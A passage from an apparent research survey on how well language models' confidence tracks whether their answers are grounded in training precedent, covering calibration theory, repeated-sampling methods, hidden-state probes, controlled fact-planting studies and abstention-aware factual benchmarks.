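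Their explanation starts from the training penalty. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Counting all the other answers as one, its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or 0.70. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.67, and pretraining should produce an improvement that simple. But the model writes one token at a time, so to make the correction it needs information about what its whole answer is likely to mean before it has written any of it. That information only has to cover which answers it tends to give, and doesn't have to include which one is right.

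Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would lower its penalty, but they assume that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in two common situations, and the researchers often found it missing in both. One is post-training that rewards preferred answers, because it doesn't use the same penalty. Of three versions of a Mistral model, the base version and the one fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than the one further trained on preferences. The other is written reasoning, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned through grade-school math problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share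 of the samples.

Most assistants are post-trained, and many reason before they answer. If six of ten replies from such an assistant agree, the answer doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of being right. Agreement can still help rank answers, and the AUROC of 0.79 came from post-trained models.

### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling assumes that a model's answers will vary when it doesn't have the right one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where they don't. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. The table gives the AUROC of several methods for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

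| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The figure of 0.46 is unsurprising, because the researchers selected the errors for their lack of variation. Right answers sometimes vary, so they can look less certain than these errors. The other rows are more informative, because those methods don't depend on variation and still did worse. The samples also came from a setting that favours likely tokens, which makes answers repeat more often than under ordinary sampling.

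Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. As Qwen and Llama models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

The method in the last row of the table gives the first model's answer to a second model and applies another probe to the second model's hidden states. This helps because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In one test, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one, and the best weighting gave the smaller model's hidden states no weight. The improvement came entirely from the larger model, so it is little evidence of what the smaller model based its answers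 on.

Agreement between samples shows that a model favours one answer, but not why. Some repeated errors are well grounded, such as the outdated answer about Messi's club. But an associated hallucination can repeat just as steadily without support from the training text, and so can a habitual guess, such as 1 January for any unknown birthday. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause repeated errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

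### Questions with several right answers

Varied answers are also ambiguous. A model asked ten times to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might answer Royalists five times and Parliamentarians five times. Both answers are correct, but the semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as if the model had split evenly between Florence and Rome when asked where Dante was born.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1, using 539 sets of three matched questions. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that is too vague to answer without clarification. The study rates each score by how well it picks out the answers to reject, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the questions with one answer and 0.43 on those with several.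 Stated confidence fell further, from 0.61 to 0.26.

Vague questions had the opposite effect and made the models look more certain than they should have been. A model may settle on one reading of "the war" and give that war's end date every time, so low semantic entropy can hide the need for clarification. Semantic entropy scored 0.44 when the test mixed vague questions with clear ones.

A second model may be able to recover some of the lost information by reading the sampled answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has this second model judge whether the answers disagree because the question is unclear or because knowledge is missing. Clarifying the questions it labelled unclear greatly reduced the uncertainty, while clarifying those it attributed to missing knowledge had little effect. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty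 Quantification* (2026) finds that a separate signal of ambiguity helps to predict errors from semantic uncertainty, but its models need training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### A larger model as the reference

Ahdritz and colleagues ran a small model and a larger one over the same passages of ordinary text to find where the small model lacked knowledge. When the small model was uncertain about the next token and the larger one was confident, they labelled the uncertainty epistemic, since a better-informed model could remove it. In a Wikipedia article on Robert Oppenheimer, for example, LLaMA 7B was uncertain whether the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, was "Max", "Arnold" or "Albert", while LLaMA 30B was far more certain.

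They then trained a probe on the small model's hidden states to predict the label without the larger model. They compared only tokens with similar entropy, so that the probe couldn't just measure how uncertain the small model was. For LLaMA 7B and 65B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, while the small model's entropy alone reached 0.54. The same probe scored 0.79 on code, so it had learned more than patterns specific to encyclopedia writing.

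These figures exclude borderline cases. Including them lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75% in one test. Ahdritz and colleagues also say the probes still miss too many cases in realistic text to be practical.

A more basic weakness of the labels is that the larger model also lacks some knowledge. If neither model has learned an obscure person's birthday, both will be uncertain, and the method will treat the date as inherently unpredictable. The method is therefore least reliable for rare facts, where a reader most needs a warning. An even larger reference model would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

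Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs only one model. In their illustration, the model completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" with Sweden at 40%, Norway at 40% and Europe at 20%. The researchers then add a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", before the original prompt as a hint and run the model again. Norway might now rise to 90%, with the other two at 5% each, which would cut the entropy from 1.52 to 0.57 bits. A hint should matter less for "Sweden has beautiful", because a hint ending in "landscapes" doesn't rule out "lakes". The researchers try several hints and take the lowest resulting entropy. A low value suggests that the model treats the question as having one answer that it lacks.

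This method resembles measuring Keynes's weight by how far new evidence shifts a belief. It worked moderately well for LLaMA 7B, with AUROCs of about 0.7, but did little better than chance for the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint regardless of the prompt.

### Predicting answers in pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) proposed changing the training instead. They collected two independent answers to each question and trained a model to predict both, letting it see the first answer before it predicted the second. Seeing the first answer improves the second prediction only if the model didn't already have the right probabilities for the answers.

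For an answer y, the method compares the probability the model gives y at first with the probability it gives y after seeing y as the first answer:

C = p(y) / p(y, having seen y)

Suppose a model can't tell apart two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If both kinds are equally common, the first flip has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. If it does, the coin is probably the first kind, and the chance of heads on its next flip rises to 0.82. The table compares this with three other cases.

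| Case | Probability of the answer | After seeing it once | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, from a coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heads, from one of the two biased coins | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| One of ten equally good examples of a desert animal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A guessed birthday | 1/365 | 1 | 0.003 |

The animal and the birthday both have low probabilities, but only the birthday has a low C. Semantic entropy misses this distinction. The two probabilities also show how far off the model may be. For the biased coins, 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) is 0.16. The square root of that, 0.4, is the difference between each coin's true chance of heads and the model's 50%.

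Johnson and colleagues prove that this works if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. Some of the model's answers may be ones that the source of its training answers would never have produced. The share of such answers is at most 1 minus the average C over all the answers the model gives, so a model that answers only when C is above 0.95 would keep that share below 5%.

The test used a small language model trained to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones, so the model had more evidence about them. The rate of false statements was usually at or slightly below the predicted limit. Filtering by C gave false-statement rates similar to or lower than those from filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. Some values of C were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model,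 and a few exceeded 10,000.

Suitable data is hard to find. Two people can label the same photograph, but most of the text in a pretraining set has only one continuation, and copies of a web page aren't independent answers. C measures agreement with the people who supplied the answers, so if they shared a misconception, a model that had learned it would get a C of 1.

Later work generalises the idea. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) trains on several answers per question instead of two, and proves guarantees for a limited number of answers. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) considers models that give a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single one. It calls such a model *epistemically calibrated* if, among all cases given the same spread, the outcome's frequency equals the spread's average. For example, a model might give an average of 50%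 both in cases with a narrow spread and in equally many with a wide one, while the outcome occurs in 60% of the narrow cases and 40% of the wide ones. This model is not epistemically calibrated, but it would look perfectly calibrated on an ordinary test that pools the cases, because the outcome occurs in half of them overall.

However, the definition doesn't check whether the width is informative. A model could start with calibrated probabilities, attach a narrow or wide spread to each at random, and still satisfy the definition. Two answers to the same question can reveal this, because they show how much the true probabilities vary among cases that the model treats alike.

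### Distance in hidden states

Distance methods need only one answer from the model. They collect the hidden states behind answers known to be good and measure how unusual a new answer's hidden states are by comparison. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which in its squared form is

D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new hidden state, μ is the average of the reference states, and Σ describes how much each of their entries varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose the reference states have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 5 in another, with no correlation between them. A state 3 units from the average in the first direction scores 9, but a state 3 units away in the second scores only 0.36, because differences of that size are common in that direction.

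This works well for detecting unusual inputs to text classifiers, but earlier versions for generated text, which typically averaged the hidden states over a whole answer before measuring the distance, did worse than trivial baselines. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure the distance at each token and then average the distances, so that one odd token can still stand out. They repeat this in every layer, reduce the layer scores to ten numbers, and fit a linear regression to predict the answer's quality. One version also uses the answer's probability.

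They tested the approach on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets covering summaries, mathematics and several kinds of question answering. They report that the token-level distance matched or beat the best existing methods and that the regression improved substantially on them, including on kinds of data it hadn't been fitted to. The approach also takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to answer ten times.

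A short distance could mean that a new answer closely follows a case from training, but the method doesn't establish that, because its reference states come from the model's own answers to a sample of prompts. Vazhentsev and colleagues avoided the pretraining data because it is vast, seldom public and includes tasks that models do badly. Also, μ is a single average over all the good answers in a layer. An average can be far from every item it includes, so a new state can be close to μ without resembling any of the good answers. Training-data density at least compares a question with actual training text.

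The regression is trained to predict answer quality, which moves the score further from grounding. It will give weight to any pattern in the distances that goes with good answers, whether they were recalled, derived or easy to guess. It may miss errors about familiar subjects, since the hidden states behind associated hallucinations look much like those behind correct answers. To test whether distance tracks precedent, one could take a model with public training data and compare each answer's distance with the number of training documents that support it.

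### Checking recall before checking stability

An engineer who wanted to use AI in critical applications tried a method in 2026 that needs only a chat window. It adds a check for missing knowledge to repeated sampling, in two steps:

1. With web search off, ask a simple, checkable question about the topic. If the model declines to answer, don't rely on it for that topic.
2. If it does answer, turn web search on and ask the real question several times in separate conversations. The more the answers vary, the less they deserve trust.

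The test covered eight sports leagues, from the American National Football League to the Finnish women's basketball league, and four models: Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. The main question was a league's total playing time, in hours, in the season ending in 2023. Each model answered it five times per league in each of two runs, giving 320 answers. Another 320 questions tested recall of the winning score in the final game of each of five seasons.

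Answers to the main question were numbers, so the engineer could measure how close they came:

accuracy = 1 − |answer − true value| / true value

stability = 1 − standard deviation / mean

Across all 64 sets of five answers, stability explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.94). Removing the 12 sets where the model had declined the recall question raised R² to 0.995. Stated confidence explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.02).

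The filter removed some of the errors that repeated sampling can't catch. ChatGPT-5-mini, for instance, consistently overestimated the number of games in the Finnish league, so its answers were stable but wrong. The filter checked only whether the model gave a recall answer, not whether that answer was right, so it works only if the model sometimes declines to answer. Gemini 3 Flash always guessed, even about seasons after its training ended, so the filter couldn't remove any of its answers.

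The fit is nearly perfect partly because accuracy and stability are calculated from the same five numbers. If four answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too high, average accuracy is 94% and stability is about 89%. If the fifth is only 10% too high, they are 98% and 96%. Whenever most answers are right and one is off, both measures fall. Here, 93% of answers were more than 90% accurate, so a few outliers had a large influence on the fit. The relationship might be much weaker for a question about a birthplace, where an answer can't be nearly right.

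The comparison with stated confidence is also uneven, because the model may be estimating the chance that its number is correct, while the graph shows how close the number was to the correct one.

The engineer developed the procedure on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where the fitted line missed average accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. But both halves used the same eight leagues and the same main question, so the test doesn't show that the line would hold for another subject. The averages also don't show how well the method would judge a single answer, which is what a user has to decide about. The engineer called the work exploratory and meant it to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

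Web search also complicates the link to grounding, because five matching answers may reflect one easily found page rather than anything the model learned in training. The recall question, asked with search off, is the only part of the procedure that tests the model's memory directly, but it tests a different fact from the one the user wants.

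## Testing whether confidence separates precedents from guesses

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. Half are based on precedent, and 95% of those are right. The other half are guesses, and 45% of those are right. If the model states 70% confidence for every answer, its ECE is zero, because 700 of the 1,000 answers are right, and its AUROC is 0.5. If it states 95% for the precedent-based answers and 45% for the guesses, its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is about 0.80. The AUROC comes from comparing each of the 700 right answers with each of the 300 wrong ones, which makes 210,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 130,625 of them, and the two tie in 73,750, which each count as half.

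Even an AUROC of 0.80 doesn't prove that the model is separating precedents from guesses, because its confidence might depend on something else, such as how easy a question looks. Suppose it states 95% confidence for half of the precedent-based answers and half of the guesses, and 45% for the rest. All of the precedent-based answers given at 95% are right, as are 90% of those given at 45%, while the guesses are right 90% of the time at 95% and never at 45%.

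| What the model states | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence in precedent-based answers (95% right) | Average confidence in guesses (45% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everything | 0 | 0.50 | 70% | 70% |
| 95% for precedents, 45% for guesses | 0 | 0.80 | 95% | 45% |
| 95% or 45%, by how easy the question looks | 0 | 0.80 | 70% | 70% |

No score based only on confidence and correctness can distinguish the last two models, because they have the same number of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. One such score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can minimise ECE, but not the Brier score, by always stating its average accuracy. The model that always says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.21, which is worse than the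 0.1475 that the other two both get.

### Calibration within groups

Telling them apart requires a label for each answer that says which group it belongs to. Confidence is calibrated within a group if, at every confidence level, the share of that group's answers that are right matches the stated figure. The error for a group g is

error(g) = Σ P(v | g) × (v − accuracy(v, g))²

where v runs over the confidence levels and P(v | g) is the share of the group's answers at that level. The model that always says 70% has an error of 0.25², or 0.0625, in both groups. It is 25 points too low on precedents and 25 points too high on guesses, and the two cancel out in the overall ECE.

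*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a realistic example of a score that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Such differences between groups are common in practice. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) finds large differences in accuracy among answers with the same confidence level, both between groups that the researchers defined and between groups that an algorithm found. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses it to correct the scores of automatic answer checkers, so that a score means the same for medical questions as for others.

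In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested only familiar cases, using 7,731 facts common enough to have probably appeared in pretraining text. Each model chose from a fixed list of answers, and its confidence was the probability it gave that answer. Most models were overconfident even on these facts. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.35 for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging over five wordings of each fact cut the gaps to 0.09 and 0.05.

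Even within groups, calibration measures only whether confidence matches the chance of being right, so a 50% forecast about a fair coin and one about an obscure birthplace can both be well calibrated. The method also depends on accurate labels, and the experiments below differ mainly in how they decide what counts as a precedent.

### Questions sorted by popularity

The easiest labels to get come from estimates of exposure, such as Wikipedia page views. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) uses popularity as an estimate of exposure and compares it with accuracy and with the average probability of the answer's tokens. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence doesn't fall in proportion as facts become less popular. Confidence that falls too little still indicates something about exposure, but it leads readers to trust answers about obscure subjects too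 much.

Questions about less popular subjects also tend to be harder, and confidence responds too little to difficulty as well as to popularity. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, based on how close an answer must come to the true value. Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) grew as the permitted margin shrank. A narrower margin makes a question harder without changing how much training text supports the answer. Overconfidence on obscure questions may therefore come from their difficulty rather than from a failure to notice missing precedents.

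The choice of questions also matters. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compares correct answers with fabricated ones in four families of open models. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so the models were usually more confident in the fabrications. Gemma 3 27B had reached 0.71 on trivia questions. Higher stated confidence can evidently mean that an answer is more likely or less likely to be correct, depending on the model and on which answers the researchers compare.

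### When the popular option is wrong

In a more controlled study, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied the popularity of the answer options while keeping the questions fixed. They turned 12,210 factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4o to propose 20 wrong answers to each. They scored every option by its Wikipedia page views, with the most viewed option in a question scoring 1, and then built six versions of each question. In one version, called the popular trap, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. In another, all three were less popular.

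The researchers gave the questions to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured confidence as the probability of the option each model chose. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular that option was, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. On its face, the models' confidence failed to reflect how likely they were to be right.

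Most of that fall comes from how the researchers built the questions. According to their appendix, the figures are for the popular trap, where the most popular option is always wrong. A right answer can count as highly popular only if it scores above 0.7 and three wrong options still score higher. A program that picked options at random would also be wrong nearly every time it chose a highly popular one, and its confidence would also be constant. The appendix gives slightly different accuracies of 0.46, 0.57 and 0.04 for low, medium and high popularity, so accuracy rises before it falls.

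Accuracy, averaged over models and question sets, barely changed with the choice of wrong options. It was 42.5% when they were chosen at random, 43.8% in the trap, where all of them were more popular than the right answer, and 43.3% when the right answer was the most popular. Abdallah and colleagues also report that 99.8% of the errors on questions the models could answer without options went to something more popular than the right answer, but in the trap every error does. About 29% of the errors in the trap became right answers when the wrong options were obscure. Since overall accuracy was nearly the same, roughly as many right answers must have become errors.

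Two other results are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7% in the trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%, so popular wrong options do reduce these stronger models' accuracy somewhat. However, the study couldn't measure their confidence because it had no token probabilities for them. In the version where the right choice was "None of the above", the open models picked it only 14.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 3.2% of one set of these questions, with an average confidence of 0.53. That suggests a real bias against rejecting every named option, at least in small models.

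The study therefore doesn't establish that confidence doesn't depend on grounding in general. Establishing that would require questions whose popular options are right about as often as obscure ones, so that the design didn't determine each group's accuracy.

### Crossing certainty with knowledge

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly and by its certainty in the wrong answer.

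| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Doesn't know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question six times. A question counted as known to a model if the model was right all six times, and as unknown if it was never right. Few questions fell in between. About two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA counted as known, and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

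The researchers then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by asking for accuracy or adding a persona. The models now got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

To check that these errors differed from those caused by missing knowledge, the researchers shifted the model's hidden states towards those typical of right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Most errors remained in both cases, so the result supports the division but doesn't show that every answer was classified correctly.

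The researchers measured certainty using token probabilities or repeated sampling, and set the cutoff for high certainty where it best separated right answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were above the cutoff. The figure depends a good deal on the measure. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it was 40% with the probability of the first token and 20% with semantic entropy. High-certainty errors also recurred across prompts more often than randomly selected errors did, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

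With natural prompts, errors affected roughly 4% to 11% of the known questions, so confident errors affected at most about one in twenty. A rule that abstains only when certainty is low will miss these errors. When Simhi and colleagues compared ways of catching errors, methods based on certainty did well overall but much worse on confident errors.

High certainty therefore isn't a sign that the model has followed a precedent, even when it has one. But *HACK* uses "knowledge" to mean a record of right answers, so it would count a consistently lucky guess as knowledge and a well-documented fact the model can't recall as ignorance.

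*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer division. It collects 100 answers to 20 wordings of a question and applies a series of statistical tests to see which options the model favours. The model's knowledge is *consistent* if it favours one option, *conflicting* if it favours several, and *absent* if it favours none or mostly gives invalid replies. Consistent and conflicting knowledge can each be correct or wrong, which makes five states in all. Entropy alone can miss these distinctions. A model that splits its answers 45%, 45% and 10% has about the same entropy, 1.37 bits, as one that splits them 60%, 20% and 20%, though only the second has a clear favourite.

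Across nine models, consistent answers, whether right or wrong, were more common than conflicting ones. The "absent" state comes closest to identifying a guess, but it misses habitual guesses, which would count as consistently wrong.

### Facts planted in training

Researchers who invent the facts a model learns don't have to estimate how often it saw them in training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trains small models on biographies of imaginary people (64,000 in the default setup for the fine-tuning experiments). Because these people don't exist, a model has no precedent for anyone left out of its training text and can only guess when asked about that person.

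The study measures overconfidence with the training penalty. Suppose a detail has 100 equally common values. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each a probability of 1%, for an average penalty of ln 100, or 4.61. If it instead puts 50% on one value and spreads the rest evenly, its average penalty rises to 5.24. A penalty above the no-knowledge level on unseen people therefore indicates unjustified confidence.

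The models showed this overconfidence about people who were not in their training data. But they were less confident in those invented answers than in answers about people who were, so their probabilities partly separated the two groups. This is the cleanest evidence of such a separation because the researchers knew exactly which answers the training data supported. However, the evidence covers only token probabilities in small models trained on one kind of text, and doesn't show whether an assistant would state a lower confidence when guessing.

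*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) controls how often each fact appears in the training data. Its main experiments use n-gram models, simple programs that predict each item from the few before it. Each model learns from 10,000 invented statements and then generates 10,000 of its own. Miscalibration rose with the share of facts that appeared once. In a further experiment, the researchers kept that share fixed and altered the model's learned counts to see how hallucination changes with miscalibration alone. But calibration here describes the probabilities a model gives to the statements it produces, and doesn't show whether the model would doubt a particular one.

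Planting facts in a finished model takes less compute but can damage what the model already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a mixture of known and new facts reached 93% accuracy on other facts it already knew, but that accuracy fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed level when the researchers left the new facts out. A change in confidence after such training could reflect damage to old knowledge, so a fair test needs a comparison model trained without the new facts.

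The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) applies the idea to derived answers. It describes how to fine-tune a model on a fabricated corpus and measure its probabilities for 81 simple additions. The software feeds each candidate answer through the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This gives an exact figure even for answers the model would never write unprompted. A researcher can then compare the model's probability for a false sum with what the corpus taught, and check whether the error has spread to other sums.

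### Familiar problems with one decisive change

A question can also look like a precedent without being one. "What has hands but can't clap?" is a familiar riddle, and the answer is a clock. If "can't" becomes "can", the answer is a person, but a model that follows the precedent will still reply "a clock".

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests nine models on genuine riddles and on look-alikes of this kind. The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the look-alikes. Memory explains part of the difference. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and those that recalled more also solved more genuine riddles, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The models read the look-alikes more literally than the genuine riddles, so they responded to some difference between the two, but often not strongly enough to change the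 answer.

The same happens with logic puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models had close to perfect accuracy on the standard versions, but its accuracy dropped sharply on altered ones. The most common errors were repeating the original puzzle's solution and over-elaborating. Prompting for structured reasoning helped reliably but didn't close the gap.

These two experiments measure accuracy. To test confidence, researchers would have to ask the model how confident it is on both versions of each problem, then compare the drop in confidence with the drop in accuracy. If a model's confidence reflected the missing precedent, its average should fall by about 34 points, as accuracy did in the riddle experiment. A model that stayed at 85% confidence on both versions would be calibrated on the original riddles but badly overconfident on the look-alikes.

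*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) comes closer to that by examining how models judge their own ability. It finds that memorising the solutions to some problems makes models confident that they can solve others of similar complexity. Their judgments were also inconsistent. This suggests that a familiar problem, like a familiar name, can make a model more confident in an answer even when the familiarity isn't evidence for that answer.

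### Asking the model where its answer came from

The most direct test would be to ask the model whether it recalled an answer, worked it out or guessed. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes a related experiment, based on the human experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. When a model can't produce a word, it may report either that it knows the word but can't retrieve it, or that it doesn't know it. The researchers separately test whether it can recognise the word. If the reports are informative, the model should claim to know mainly the words it can recognise.

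The researchers measured this with an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that a model claims to know a word it recognises with the odds for a word it doesn't. A value of 1 means the claim carries no information. The claims did not separate the two kinds of failure. Some models rarely made them, so the researchers asked again straight after rejecting a wrong answer. This raised the rate of claims to between 78% and 99% in four of eight settings, but the odds ratio was still only 1.06. At that ratio, a model that claims to know 78% of the words it can recognise would also claim to know about 77% of those it can't.

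*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests why such reports may be uninformative. It compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they do, and finds that the descriptions fit other models about as well as the model that gave them. The descriptions remained poor even when the researchers showed the model the exact item they would test it on. A model's account of where its answers come from may likewise repeat what people generally write about AI systems.

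A coarser question is whether models can tell a question with no definite answer from one that is beyond their ability. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. The models could answer, say that the question had no definite answer, or say that it was beyond their ability. Each kind of refusal is scored by F1, which is high only if a model gives that refusal in most of the cases where it is correct and few of the cases where it is not. The table shows the scores for three models, one of them in two versions.

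| Model | Knowledge: no definite answer | Knowledge: beyond ability | Mathematics: no definite answer | Mathematics: beyond ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 67 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 29 | 58 | 71 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73 | 53 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 68 | 41 | 68 | 0 |

Most models were better at spotting a faulty factual question than at saying that a sound one was too hard for them. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, answered 80% of the mathematics questions correctly and almost never attributed a failure to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a model to expect a solution. However, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acknowledged its limits on knowledge questions more often in thinking mode.

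Two features of the test limit what the scores can show. The unanswerable mathematics questions are standard school and competition problems with information removed, while the answerable ones are at olympiad level, so a model could partly separate them by style or difficulty. The test also counts every answerable question that a model declines as one it failed. A model could therefore score perfectly on admitting its limits by declining all of them, including those it would have got right, so the scores make sense only alongside accuracy.

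Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested more literally whether models remember where a word came from. In each word pair, either the user supplied the second word or the model made one up. The six open models then had to say which had happened. When asked straight after the pair, the models always recognised their own words, and Llama 3.3 70B recognised at least 94% of the user's.

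When the question came only after a whole block of pairs, the models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. These average 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the difference came from a bias toward crediting the user. Feedback after each answer brought both figures to about 57%, which removed the bias on average but left the models no better at telling the sources apart. After accounting for other factors, Ranjan and colleagues found that confidence in these delayed judgments didn't predict whether they were right.

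These sources are all in the conversation, so the model can still attend to the original text. It has no such record of its training documents. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the model can tell a remembered birthday from an invented one, though a poor score is a reason to doubt what it says about where any statement came from.

### How current frontier models score

Developers and testers of the strongest models rely mostly on factual tests that give some credit for abstention. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs AA-Omniscience, which covers economically relevant subjects. Google's SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of SimpleQA Verified and scores it differently, as its *SimpleQA Verified* page describes. Each scoring rule implies a confidence level above which guessing has a higher expected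 score than abstaining.

| Test | Main score | When a guess raises the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience Index | Percentage right minus percentage wrong | When its chance of being right is above 50% |
| SimpleQA Verified, Google's version | Harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and on attempted ones | When that chance is above half the current score |
| SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI's version | Percentage right | Always |

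The middle rule follows from the formula for the score, 2c / (1 + a), where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted. A model that answers 60% of all questions correctly and attempts 80% scores 0.67, so any guess with more than a 33% chance of being right will raise its score. Epoch AI's version no longer tests abstention because, since August 2026, its prompt has included an instruction not to abstain.

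Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the frontier models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67.

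Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, so its index of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and left 9% unanswered. Fable 5.2 got 79% right and about 12% wrong, and also left 9% unanswered. The gain came from getting more questions right and from leaving unanswered a larger share of those it didn't get right, about 43% instead of 27%.

The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining. On the earlier leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question, so the figure isn't evidence that it knows which of its answers are guesses. On the later leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate.

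These tests record only whether an answer was right, wrong or missing, so they don't measure grounding. Training on the test questions can also distort a model's results, and Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. If so, the model's right answers reflect that exposure more than its knowledge of obscure facts.

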